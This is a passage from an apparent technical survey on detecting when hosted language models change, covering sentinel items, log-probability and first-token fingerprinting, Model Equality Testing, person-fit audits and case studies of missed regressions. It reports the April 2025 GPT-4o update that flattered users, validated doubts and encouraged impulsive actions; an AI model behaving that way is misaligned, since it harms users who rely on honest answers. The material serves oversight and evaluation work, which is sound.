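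The rule applies to the average failure rate over the prompts tested, so the choice of prompts matters. A one-in-a-thousand failure may mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand runs, or that one prompt in a thousand always fails. Running a single prompt 3,000 times would be enough in the first case, but in the second, repeating a prompt that works will never reveal the failure. Three thousand different prompts, drawn at random from the kind of use that concerns the evaluator, give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in both cases.

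Seeing a failure takes fewer runs than showing that its rate has changed. If the old version never fails during testing, the new one must fail at least six times in the same number of runs for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the new version fails once in a thousand runs on average, the evaluator needs about 7,900 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of seeing six or more failures. A small panel can't detect such a change in any capability or safety behavior, however well the evaluator chooses its items.

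One alternative is to search for prompts that cause the failure, as red teams do, which can find failures much faster than random sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that discovering a failure does not show how probable it is, and that prompts found by one search method may not carry over to another. A new version that resists last year's attacks may have become safer, or just vulnerable to different attacks.

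Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test. Each test query has some probability of producing a given bad behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can be used to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test, for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. An evaluator could compare two versions' forecasts without waiting for either to fail. The evaluator would still have to estimate very small probabilities for individual queries, and a forecast from one kind of query may not hold for another.

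### Items that every past version passed

Calibration drops items that every model in the response matrix passed, because an item without variance can't help rank those models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items at this step, a count that also includes items without valid answers and any that every model failed.

Yet some of these items test the behavior that developers least want to lose. If every model so far has refused to explain how to poison a water supply, a new version that agrees to explain it may be showing the first sign of a safety regression. A *sentinel item* is an item that every past version passed and the evaluator keeps because a failure would matter. An easy arithmetic question that every version answered correctly is a sentinel item only if someone depends on the answer.

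The Kullback–Leibler information from earlier shows why a sentinel can be worth including in a panel. If an update lowers an item's pass probability from 0.999 to 0.9, each run of the new version gives on average 0.37 units of evidence that something changed. An item that falls by about the same amount in the middle of the range, from 0.55 to 0.45, gives only 0.02. Fisher information ranks the two items the other way round. With equal discriminations, the mid-range item has about 250 times as much information at the old version's ability, so a panel chosen by Fisher information would never include the sentinel.

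This advantage exists only if the sentinel changes, and most never will. The argument for keeping them is that an update can break the model's assumptions by damaging one easy behavior but not harder ones. Neither Fonseca Rivera and colleagues nor Spagliardi and colleagues tested how often the items they dropped would have revealed such damage.

There are more candidate sentinels than dropped items, because a sentinel only needs to have been passed by every past version of the monitored model, not by every model. If a model passed 999 of 1,000 red-team prompts, all 999 are candidates, including many that weaker models fail. The evaluator should include some harmless requests that the model has always answered as well as harmful ones that it has always refused, because otherwise a version that refuses everything will pass every sentinel.

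### Reliability on easy items

A perfect record from single runs doesn't rule out rare failures. If 192 models each passed an item once, their average failure rate on it could still be as high as 1.6 percent by the rule of three.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how consistently current models handle easy tasks. This Google benchmark has 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. For the main score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

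The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter score. Given several tries, the same five could solve every family, so the problem was inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the share of families that a model solved every time was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points below the share that it solved at least once.

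The errors also cluster. If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right in only 61 percent of families. The actual figure was 85.8 percent, so most families were very reliable and a minority accounted for most of the errors. This makes it easier to choose sentinels, because repeated runs on the old version can weed out unreliable candidates. Testing close variants also helps, because a model may answer one wording correctly every time and fail another.

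The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on easy items in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. So they too excluded the tasks that every model passed. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and the exam does not test refusals. Its results give a reason to measure the reliability of sentinels, but they can't be used as an estimate of it.

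### False alarms and cost

Suppose a panel has 100 sentinels, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent under both model versions. At least one will fail in 63 percent of panel runs even though nothing has changed. An evaluator who flags every failure as a possible change will soon learn to ignore the flags.

Rerunning the failed items solves most of this problem and takes few extra runs, because few items fail. If the evaluator reruns each failed sentinel ten times and raises an alarm only after at least two more failures, the false alarm rate in this example drops below half a percent. A sentinel that now fails half the time will still trigger the alarm in about half of panel runs, because the reruns will nearly always confirm a first failure. One that fails a tenth of the time will trigger it in fewer than 3 percent, so a panel that starts with one run per sentinel mainly catches large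 changes. Some failures are serious enough that someone should read the answer even if the failure doesn't recur.

Unreliable scoring also causes false alarms. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to the same hosted models again, a median of 2.8 percent of results changed on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a classifier, and 25 percent changed on TruthfulQA, where a pass depends on whether a similarity score crosses a threshold. Items that always pass should change less often than these medians suggest, but a sentinel still needs a scoring rule that produces few borderline cases.

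Running sentinels takes very little compute when they are short prompts. When each item is a long agent task and the total number is fixed, however, every sentinel takes the place of an item that could measure something else. Giving half of a 100-item panel to sentinels leaves 50 items for everything else, which raises the smallest detectable average change by about 41 percent, from 13.7 to 19.4 points in the earlier example. Even if 50 sentinels drawn at random from a large pool all pass, up to 6 percent of the pool may still have begun to fail. With so few places, it therefore makes more sense to start with the failures that would do the most harm than to draw sentinels at random.

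## Detecting that a model is different without knowing how

A panel shows whether behavior changed on tasks that an evaluator chose. Someone who relies on a hosted model may also want to know whether it is still the same system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) separates these two questions. A safety finding about a hosted model assumes that the tested system behaved well and that the same name still refers to that system, and either assumption can be false while the other is true.

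A test that detects a change in a model may reveal nothing about whether the change matters, as two alarms on live services show. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a change detected in December 2025 in a model served by the hosting company Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a change detected in January 2026 in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, hosted by Together AI. The company's changelog showed that it had redirected requests to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Both alarms were correct, but the hardware switch may have made no practical difference to customers.

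Providers' labels don't establish whether two responses came from the same model. OpenAI's older interface returns a code called system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 identical requests to six model names over two months in 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19 percent of a name's responses. Even names for dated snapshots returned dozens of codes, so an evaluator who treated every new code as a change would get constant alarms.

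### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to monitor *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve models. Their method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. It repeats this request to build up a sample, then compares an old sample with a new one:

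S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(new) − āᵢ(old)|

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in a sample, and n is the number of different tokens returned. If three tokens average −0.4, −1.6 and −2.3 in the old sample and −0.5, −1.4 and −2.3 in the new one, S is 0.1. Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method shuffles the version labels many times, as Xu and Wu did. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the observed one.

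One short prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model alter all of its weights, and so alter its response to every prompt at least slightly. Longer prompts, of about 33 tokens, improved detection by only about 1 percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built *TinyChange*, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. The copies are made by ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning (which trains a small set of added weights), removing weights, or adding random noise to the weights. Each type of change is applied in a range of sizes. Fine-tuning, for example, runs from 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. The table gives average results for five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

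| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing (described below) | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one response per prompt per hour. Each test in the table used ten responses per prompt from each version, so an evaluator on this schedule would need ten hours to collect a new sample.

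The methods differ in sensitivity much more than the overall figures show, because TinyChange includes drastic damage that any method should detect. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reached an AUC of 0.9 when a model had lost only 0.1 percent of its weights, while the algebra questions needed a loss of about 6 percent and Model Equality Testing needed 50 percent. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

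The algebra test did well overall partly because it averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so gains and losses could not cancel. A panel scored item by item can therefore also detect many changes of system, but it costs much more to run.

This sensitivity has little to do with whether a change matters. One step of fine-tuning on a single conversation probably wouldn't measurably change any pass rate. On one live endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software.

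Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for up to several months each and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. There were no alarms on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including one of the dated snapshots that later returned many different system_fingerprint codes. The providers that replied to questions did not confirm or deny specific changes, so the false alarm rate is unknown. It is probably low, since an alarm required an S above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so this rule probably missed many of the small changes the method could detect in the laboratory.

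### When only the text is available

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a follow-up method that needs only the first token of each answer. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. The exceptions are *border inputs*, prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can make it start with the same one of them every time.

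Border inputs are a special case of choosing items by Fisher information. If the two leading tokens have scores that differ by g, the model picks the first with probability p = σ(g/T) at temperature T. The information that one answer gives about g is

p(1 − p)/T²

This is the formula for a two-parameter item with discrimination 1/T. Lowering the temperature makes the item more discriminating, but this helps only if p stays near one half, which requires an almost exact tie. The method finds such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers differ.

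With five border inputs and three answers to each, the method had an AUC of 0.90 on an extended version of TinyChange, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. The researchers found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. But border inputs are specific to a model, so an evaluator may have to find new ones after each change. They are also useless for judging behavior, because it rarely matters which of two tokens the model prints in response to a meaningless prompt.

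### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers. The evaluator chooses a set of prompts and samples several answers to each from a reference and from the endpoint, with the same settings. The reference can be a copy of an open model that the evaluator runs, or the endpoint's own earlier answers. For each prompt, the test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates

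D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the endpoint) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

If two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers match in 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in 10, then D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. D would be about zero if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. The p-value comes from recomputing D on pairs of samples drawn from the reference alone, or after shuffling the labels as before.

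In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried to detect watermarking and *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. They used 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with ten answers per prompt. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4 percent. Unlike a panel, a test of identity often doesn't need items on the affected behavior. The same test detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, although none of the prompts involved code.

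Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and half precision. Eleven endpoints failed. One company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The size of D is only a moderate guide to differences in quality. On a set of programming problems, it explained 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints (R² = 0.392). Some pairs gave very different answers but had almost the same accuracy, often because both models failed nearly every problem in different ways. In one pair, one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

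A passed test also doesn't prove that nothing changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Model Equality Testing detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that the test checks equality only on the sampled prompts.

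The measure of similarity determines what kind of change the test can detect. If it compares only whether two answers both passed, the same procedure tests for a change in accuracy. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for a shift in a chosen behavior, such as toxicity or translation quality, and lets the evaluator set a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The test needed hundreds of prompts, and the evaluator has to choose the behavior in advance.

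### Three audits that use past results

Scored answers to benchmark items can also reveal that a system has changed, and they give some idea of what changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested three audits based on such answers, using the safety benchmarks described in the previous section. Each requires more stored data than the one before.

| Audit | Stored data it needs | What it can detect |
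|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | Item difficulties and discriminations | Answers that don't fit the estimated ability |
| Ability shift | The same, plus the model's past ability | A general rise or fall |
| Response fingerprint | The model's past answers to the same items | Different answers at the same ability |

*Person-fit* statistics come from human exams, where an odd pattern of answers can indicate cheating or carelessness. The most common one, l_z, compares the log-likelihood ℓ of a set of answers with the value expected at the estimated ability:

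l_z = (ℓ − E[ℓ]) / √Var[ℓ]

For pass-or-fail items, this equals

l_z = Σ (xⱼ − Pⱼ)wⱼ / √(Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)wⱼ²), with wⱼ = log[Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ)]

where xⱼ is the result on item j and Pⱼ the predicted pass probability. In this invented example, two versions each pass three of six items with equal discriminations, so they have the same estimated ability.

| Predicted pass probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | l_z |
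|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.97 |
| New version | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | −2.11 |

The new version failed an easy item and passed a hard one, which makes its answers much less probable. Person-fit can therefore detect some changes in which gains and losses cancel. It would miss a swap between two items of equal difficulty, because l_z would stay the same.

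Textbook cut-offs for l_z assume that it follows a standard normal distribution. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that this assumption is wrong when ability is estimated from the same answers. l_z then varies less, so the usual cut-offs flag too few cases. A corrected statistic, l_z*, adjusts for this in long tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead set the cut-off at −0.87, the value below which 10 percent of 171 ordinary models fell, compared with −1.28 for a standard normal distribution.

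The known changes came from system prompts that made models more cautious during the test. Person-fit flagged 90 percent of runs when the change affected one category of request and 97 percent when it affected only specially marked items. It flagged only 35 percent when the model became more cautious throughout, because a model that refuses more of everything looks like an ordinary model with a higher tendency to refuse.

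These rates are rough because they come from about 30 runs of each type. They also come from prompted changes, and training may alter behavior less neatly. A 10 percent false alarm rate is also high for routine monitoring. Odd answer patterns are common among unchanged models, and *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found them at every level of accuracy on medical questions, especially among weak models. An evaluator should therefore look for a fall in l_z from the old version to the new one, since a score of −1.5 is not evidence of change if the old version also scored −1.5.

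The *ability shift* audit estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares it with a past estimate. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the smallest gap that a 40-item test can resolve at that ability level. The audit flagged 84 percent of the uniform changes, which moved the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits. The selective changes moved it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. Counting an alarm from either audit detected 94 to 97 percent of every type of change, but the combined false alarm rate is at least the 10 percent of person-fit alone.

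Ability estimates can also distinguish most pairs of models. Among 134 models, a 40-item test could separate 99.5 percent of the 8,911 pairs on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The 41 remaining pairs matter most for monitoring, because 24 of them were snapshots or size variants from the same developer. The two models in each of these 41 pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items. Some of that difference is noise, since reruns change about a quarter of TruthfulQA results, or roughly 200 items. But the difference is large enough that many of these models probably do behave differently despite having the same abilities.

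*Response fingerprints* use these differences by comparing answers item by item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-sent 500 selected items to 16 endpoints and matched each endpoint to the stored answers it most resembled. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalog entries whose answers agreed with each other slightly more than either entry's agreed with its own earlier answers, probably because both entries led to the same model.

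One endpoint's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items. That is not far above the rate at which reruns typically differ, but the noise estimate for this comparison was only 2.0 percent. An evaluator should therefore measure noise on the endpoint being monitored, with the same items and scoring, instead of using an average from other models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that even a close match shows only that behavior has continued, not that the weights are the same.

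### Which signal should lead to which test

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for what providers should do after a change. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, while drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require only updated documentation. Providers would also have to disclose any change to a component such as a safety filter. An outside evaluator usually sees the drift first and doesn't know its cause, so the evaluator should also treat drift as a reason to run the panel.

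| Signal | Next step |
|---|---|
| Announced release | Run the panel at once, since the system is known to be different |
| Change in log probabilities, border inputs or sampled text | Take a second sample to confirm it, check the provider's notes, then run the panel |
| Shift in estimated ability | Test each trait separately to find which one moved |
| Fall in person-fit at a similar ability | Compare unexpected passes and failures by topic and type of request |
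| Many changed answers at a similar ability | Repeat the changed items on both versions, or against stored repeats if the old one is gone |

Running an expensive test only when a cheap one raises an alarm can save a lot of money. At the 0.86 alarms a year that Chauvin and colleagues observed, running a $163 agent panel after each alarm would cost about $140 per endpoint per year, compared with about $8,500 for running it every week. The saving disappears on endpoints that change constantly. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues got an alarm from nearly every check of one company's version of Kimi K2, while the version hosted by the model's developer triggered none. On the unstable endpoint, another alarm gives little reason to run the panel, so a fixed schedule makes more sense.

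The panel should also run occasionally when there has been no alarm. A new safety filter that acts only on harmful requests may leave the response to the letter "x" unchanged, and a provider could shorten long answers without affecting the first token. The scheduled panel therefore needs to include requests that a one-token check can't cover, such as harmful prompts, prompts that call for long answers, and tasks that use tools.

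## How a compressed panel misses the behavior that changed

The argument for monitoring a model with a compressed benchmark is that results from past models show which items are redundant, and scores on those items will rise and fall together in the next version, so a few of them can stand for the rest.

There is good evidence that benchmarks contain redundant items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* cites studies of GSM8K, MMLU and LongBench (a test of reading long texts) in which less than 20 percent of the items gave results close to those of the full set. We can only assume that scores on the same items will rise and fall together in the next version. According to the survey, all methods built on past results depend on past patterns carrying over to the new model. Compressed scores are known to be less reliable for models much stronger than past ones. In monitoring, the assumption can fail even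 when two versions are equally strong.

### Why correlated items can change separately

A response matrix contains weak and strong models, and the strong ones pass more of nearly everything, so most items correlate whether or not they test the same skill. Height and vocabulary correlate for a similar reason in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, because older children have more of both, even though growing taller doesn't teach a child any words.

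Suppose the log-odds that a model passes an item are g + s, where g is the model's general strength and s is its particular strength on that item. If these parts vary independently, and s has the same variance for every item, the correlation between two items across models is

Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(s))

With a variance of 9 for g and 1 for s, the correlation is 0.9, and a compression method would treat the two items as near duplicates. An update changes both parts. Over many updates, the correlation between the two items' changes is

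Var(Δg) / (Var(Δg) + Var(Δs))

Successive versions usually differ little in general strength. If the change in general strength (Δg) has a variance of 0.25 and the change specific to each item (Δs) has a variance of 0.5, the changes in two items correlate at only 0.33, so the change in one predicts about a ninth of the variance in the other's.

These numbers are invented, but real upgrades also raise scores on some groups of questions and lower them on related ones. Xu and Wu broke down their SuperGPQA results by subject and by the benchmark's own difficulty labels. The table shows the average score change, in points, for some of the larger groups.

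| Group | Questions | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 135 | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Medicine | 57 | −3.2 | +6.2 |
| Science | 180 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Labelled easy | 156 | +5.3 | +3.1 |
| Labelled middle | 204 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Labelled hard | 140 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

An evaluator who used engineering questions as a proxy for medical ones would have reported a gain after the first upgrade, when medical scores fell, and no change after the second, when they rose. With 50 runs per question, noise accounts for only about one point of the medical scores, so GPT-5.5 almost certainly did worse on these 57 questions. The result might differ on another 57 medical questions.

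From GPT-5.4 to Sol, scores rose 8.4 points on the questions labeled easy and 0.1 points on those labeled hard. A panel of only hard questions, chosen on the theory that the rest are too easy for frontier models, would have missed nearly all of the improvement. The labels are also a poor guide to what is difficult for these models, since GPT-5.4 scored lower on the easy questions (64.0 percent) than on the middle ones (69.8 percent).

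However, a compression method's clusters would differ from the subject labels, so these results don't directly test whether redundant items change together. An evaluator could test that with a single update. They would group the items by how past models did on them, run every item repeatedly on the old and new versions, and check whether changes within a group are more alike than changes among randomly chosen items. If they aren't, the groups are useless for choosing a change-detection panel, however well they reproduce scores. Xu and Wu have published all their responses, so anyone with results from enough other models on the same 900 items could run this test.

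The study by She and Lin provides the closest evidence so far, because its runs come from one agent's development. Clustering questions by past results did well with 100 questions but worse than random selection with 200, so the redundancy that clustering relies on held up only partly within one system's history. The evidence is still indirect, because She and Lin measured errors in the overall score, not whether questions in a cluster changed together.

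The redundancy argument holds when an update damages a skill that many items share. Those items should get worse together, so a few of them will be enough to show the damage. But to rely on this, an evaluator has to know in advance that the next change will be of this kind.

### When gains and losses leave the ability estimate alone

A panel's summary score may not move even if the panel contains the items that changed. For the two-parameter model, we can calculate how much a set of item changes will move the estimated ability.

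The most likely ability is the one at which the discrimination-weighted number of expected passes equals the observed one. Suppose an update changes the pass probability of each item j by δⱼ, and the fitted curves described the old version correctly. With enough repeats, the new estimate θ + Δ satisfies

Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ + Δ) = Σ aⱼ(Pⱼ(θ) + δⱼ)

For a small shift, Pⱼ(θ + Δ) is about Pⱼ(θ) + aⱼPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)Δ. Substituting this on the left and solving for Δ gives

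Δ ≈ Σ aⱼδⱼ / I(θ)

where I(θ) = Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) is the panel's Fisher information. The estimate thus responds to a single number, the weighted sum of the changes.

Suppose ten items have equal discrimination, and four of them fall from a pass probability of 0.9 to 0.4 while the other six rise from 0.5 to 0.83. The losses total 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the gains total 6 × ⅓ = 2, so the estimated ability does not change, even though every item's pass probability has changed by at least ⅓.

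When items differ in discrimination (a), the ability estimate can also stay the same while the pass rate changes. Suppose the pass rate falls by 0.2 on each of two items with a = 2 and rises by 0.2 on each of eight items with a = 0.5. Weighted by a, these changes total −0.8 and +0.8, so they cancel and the ability estimate doesn't change, although the average pass rate rises by 12 percentage points. An evaluator who tracks only one of these measures can miss changes that the other would show.

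By the same formula, a narrow loss moves the estimate very little. In the earlier panel of 40 well-matched items with a = 1.5, the total information is 22.5. If one item goes from passing half the time to never passing, the estimate falls by 1.5 × 0.5 / 22.5, or 0.03 logits. With one run per item, the smallest shift this panel can reliably detect is 0.83 logits, which would require more than 20 of the 40 items to fail completely.

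In all these examples, the evaluator has the right items but misses the change by adding their results together. Comparing the two versions item by item would show it. In the ten-item example, with ten repeats per version, the average squared difference between an item's two observed pass rates would be about 0.20, compared with 0.04 if nothing had changed.

### Eighteen GPT models on one scale

A study that represents each version's ability with a single number can't detect that a version improved on some tasks and got worse on others. Xu and Wu's *Longitudinal evaluation of large language models* (2026) is one such study, covering 18 GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. It fits a dynamic item response model, which tracks ability over time, to one answer per item from each model. It then estimates how much pass probabilities changed for items of different difficulty and discrimination.

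Xu and Wu point out that all the estimated shifts between two versions have the same sign because each snapshot has only one ability value. As in any two-parameter model, only an item with negative discrimination, meaning one that stronger models tend to fail, could shift the other way.

Suppose the estimated ability rises from 0 to 1, and all items have a discrimination of 1.5. The fitted model's predicted probability of a correct answer then rises from 0.32 to 0.68 for an item of difficulty 0.5, and from 0.95 to 0.99 for an easy item of difficulty −2. If the new version had begun to fail that easy item half the time, the prediction would still show a small gain, because the model calculates the change from the item's position on the scale, and one contrary answer among many hardly affects the fit.

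Smooth curves of this kind are therefore not evidence that items move together, since the method assumes that they do. Xu and Wu note in their longitudinal study that finding changes in different directions requires looking at the flips between answers. With one answer per item, the study can't separate these flips from noise, but it can still show how general ability developed over 18 models.

### When the panel has no item on the behavior

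Cancelling changes are at least present in the data. If a behavior affects only 1 percent of a large item bank, a panel of 100 items chosen at random will contain none of those items with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The table gives the same probability for other panels and behaviors.

| Share of the bank affected | 25 items | 100 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
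| 1% | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

A fixed panel is drawn only once. If the behavior is missing from the panel, it will be missing for every later version too, even with repeats or daily runs. Drawing a new random set for each comparison, and running it on both versions, gives the evaluator another chance to include the behavior.

Even a panel that includes one affected item will often miss the change. If that item's pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the average over 100 items falls by only half a percentage point. With ten repeats per version, the item would typically pass nine times before the update and four times after it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.057 for that result, which is not significant at the 5 percent level even before correcting for testing 100 items.

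A panel chosen by past results may do worse than the random draw, because a response matrix shows only how past models differed. Suppose a bank contains 50 items that test whether a model corrects a user's false belief about medicine, and every past model passed all of them. Their columns in the matrix are identical to those of the easiest arithmetic questions, which every past model also passed. Clustering would put both kinds in one group and might keep only one arithmetic question to represent them all. Methods that rank items by discrimination would drop the whole group. But if an update made the model agree with whatever its user believes, the 50 medical items would be the most useful ones in the bank for detecting the change.

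A panel that leaves out a behavior by design will always miss a change in it. If the whole bank also leaves that behavior out, running the full benchmark will miss the change too.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The best-known miss of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

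According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately therefore could not replace testing the finished version.

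Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those that test behavior. None of the evaluations in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. A panel with ten times as many math, coding and ordinary chat items would probably have given the same reassuring result. Scoring existing chat items differently might have been enough to detect the change, for example by checking whether the model still disagreed with a user who was plainly wrong.

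OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it. A larger test could have made matters worse, because it would have measured that preference more precisely and strengthened the case for release.

The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.

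### Three bugs behind an unchanged model name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the company's serving systems that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests starting August 5. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31.

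A panel can detect this fault only if its runs go through the same routing as customers' requests, and even then its size matters. Suppose the wrong servers lowered the pass rate by 20 points on the requests that reached them. The average over all requests would fall by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points at the peak. With the same items before and after, and a noise variance of 0.10 per run as in the earlier examples, detecting the peak would take about 1,500 runs before the change and 1,500 during it. Detecting the initial fault would take more than 600,000 runs in each period.

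Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. A test of a few long conversations could therefore be badly affected or not affected at all. Many short conversations, started separately and at different times, would measure the problem more reliably.

Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious syntax errors into code. An answer with one stray foreign word can still contain the right result, so a scoring rule that checks only the result would pass it. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. Such a check doesn't require new items because it can run on the answers to existing ones.

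The remaining bug was in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's AI chips. It could make the model skip the most probable next token, but only under certain conditions, such as when the server was processing particular numbers of requests at once. The same prompt could therefore work on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating a few prompts under realistic load would have been better for finding this bug than running many new prompts once each on a lightly loaded test server.

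Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has developed tests that better separate working from broken systems, and it plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### A broader set of tests that did find the problem

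A later case better supports adding items. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Testing missed some of them, each in a different way, but not all.

On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep the text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

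So the first set of evaluations was too narrow, and other tests that could measure the loss already existed. If the drop was three percentage points, detecting it on a fixed set of items would take about 1,700 runs with each prompt, under the same assumptions as before, so even a 100-item panel drawn from the right evaluation would probably have missed it.

The second change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Benchmark items normally start in a fresh session and run without a long pause, so adding thousands more would not have triggered the bug, though a single item that waited more than an hour before its second message might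 have.

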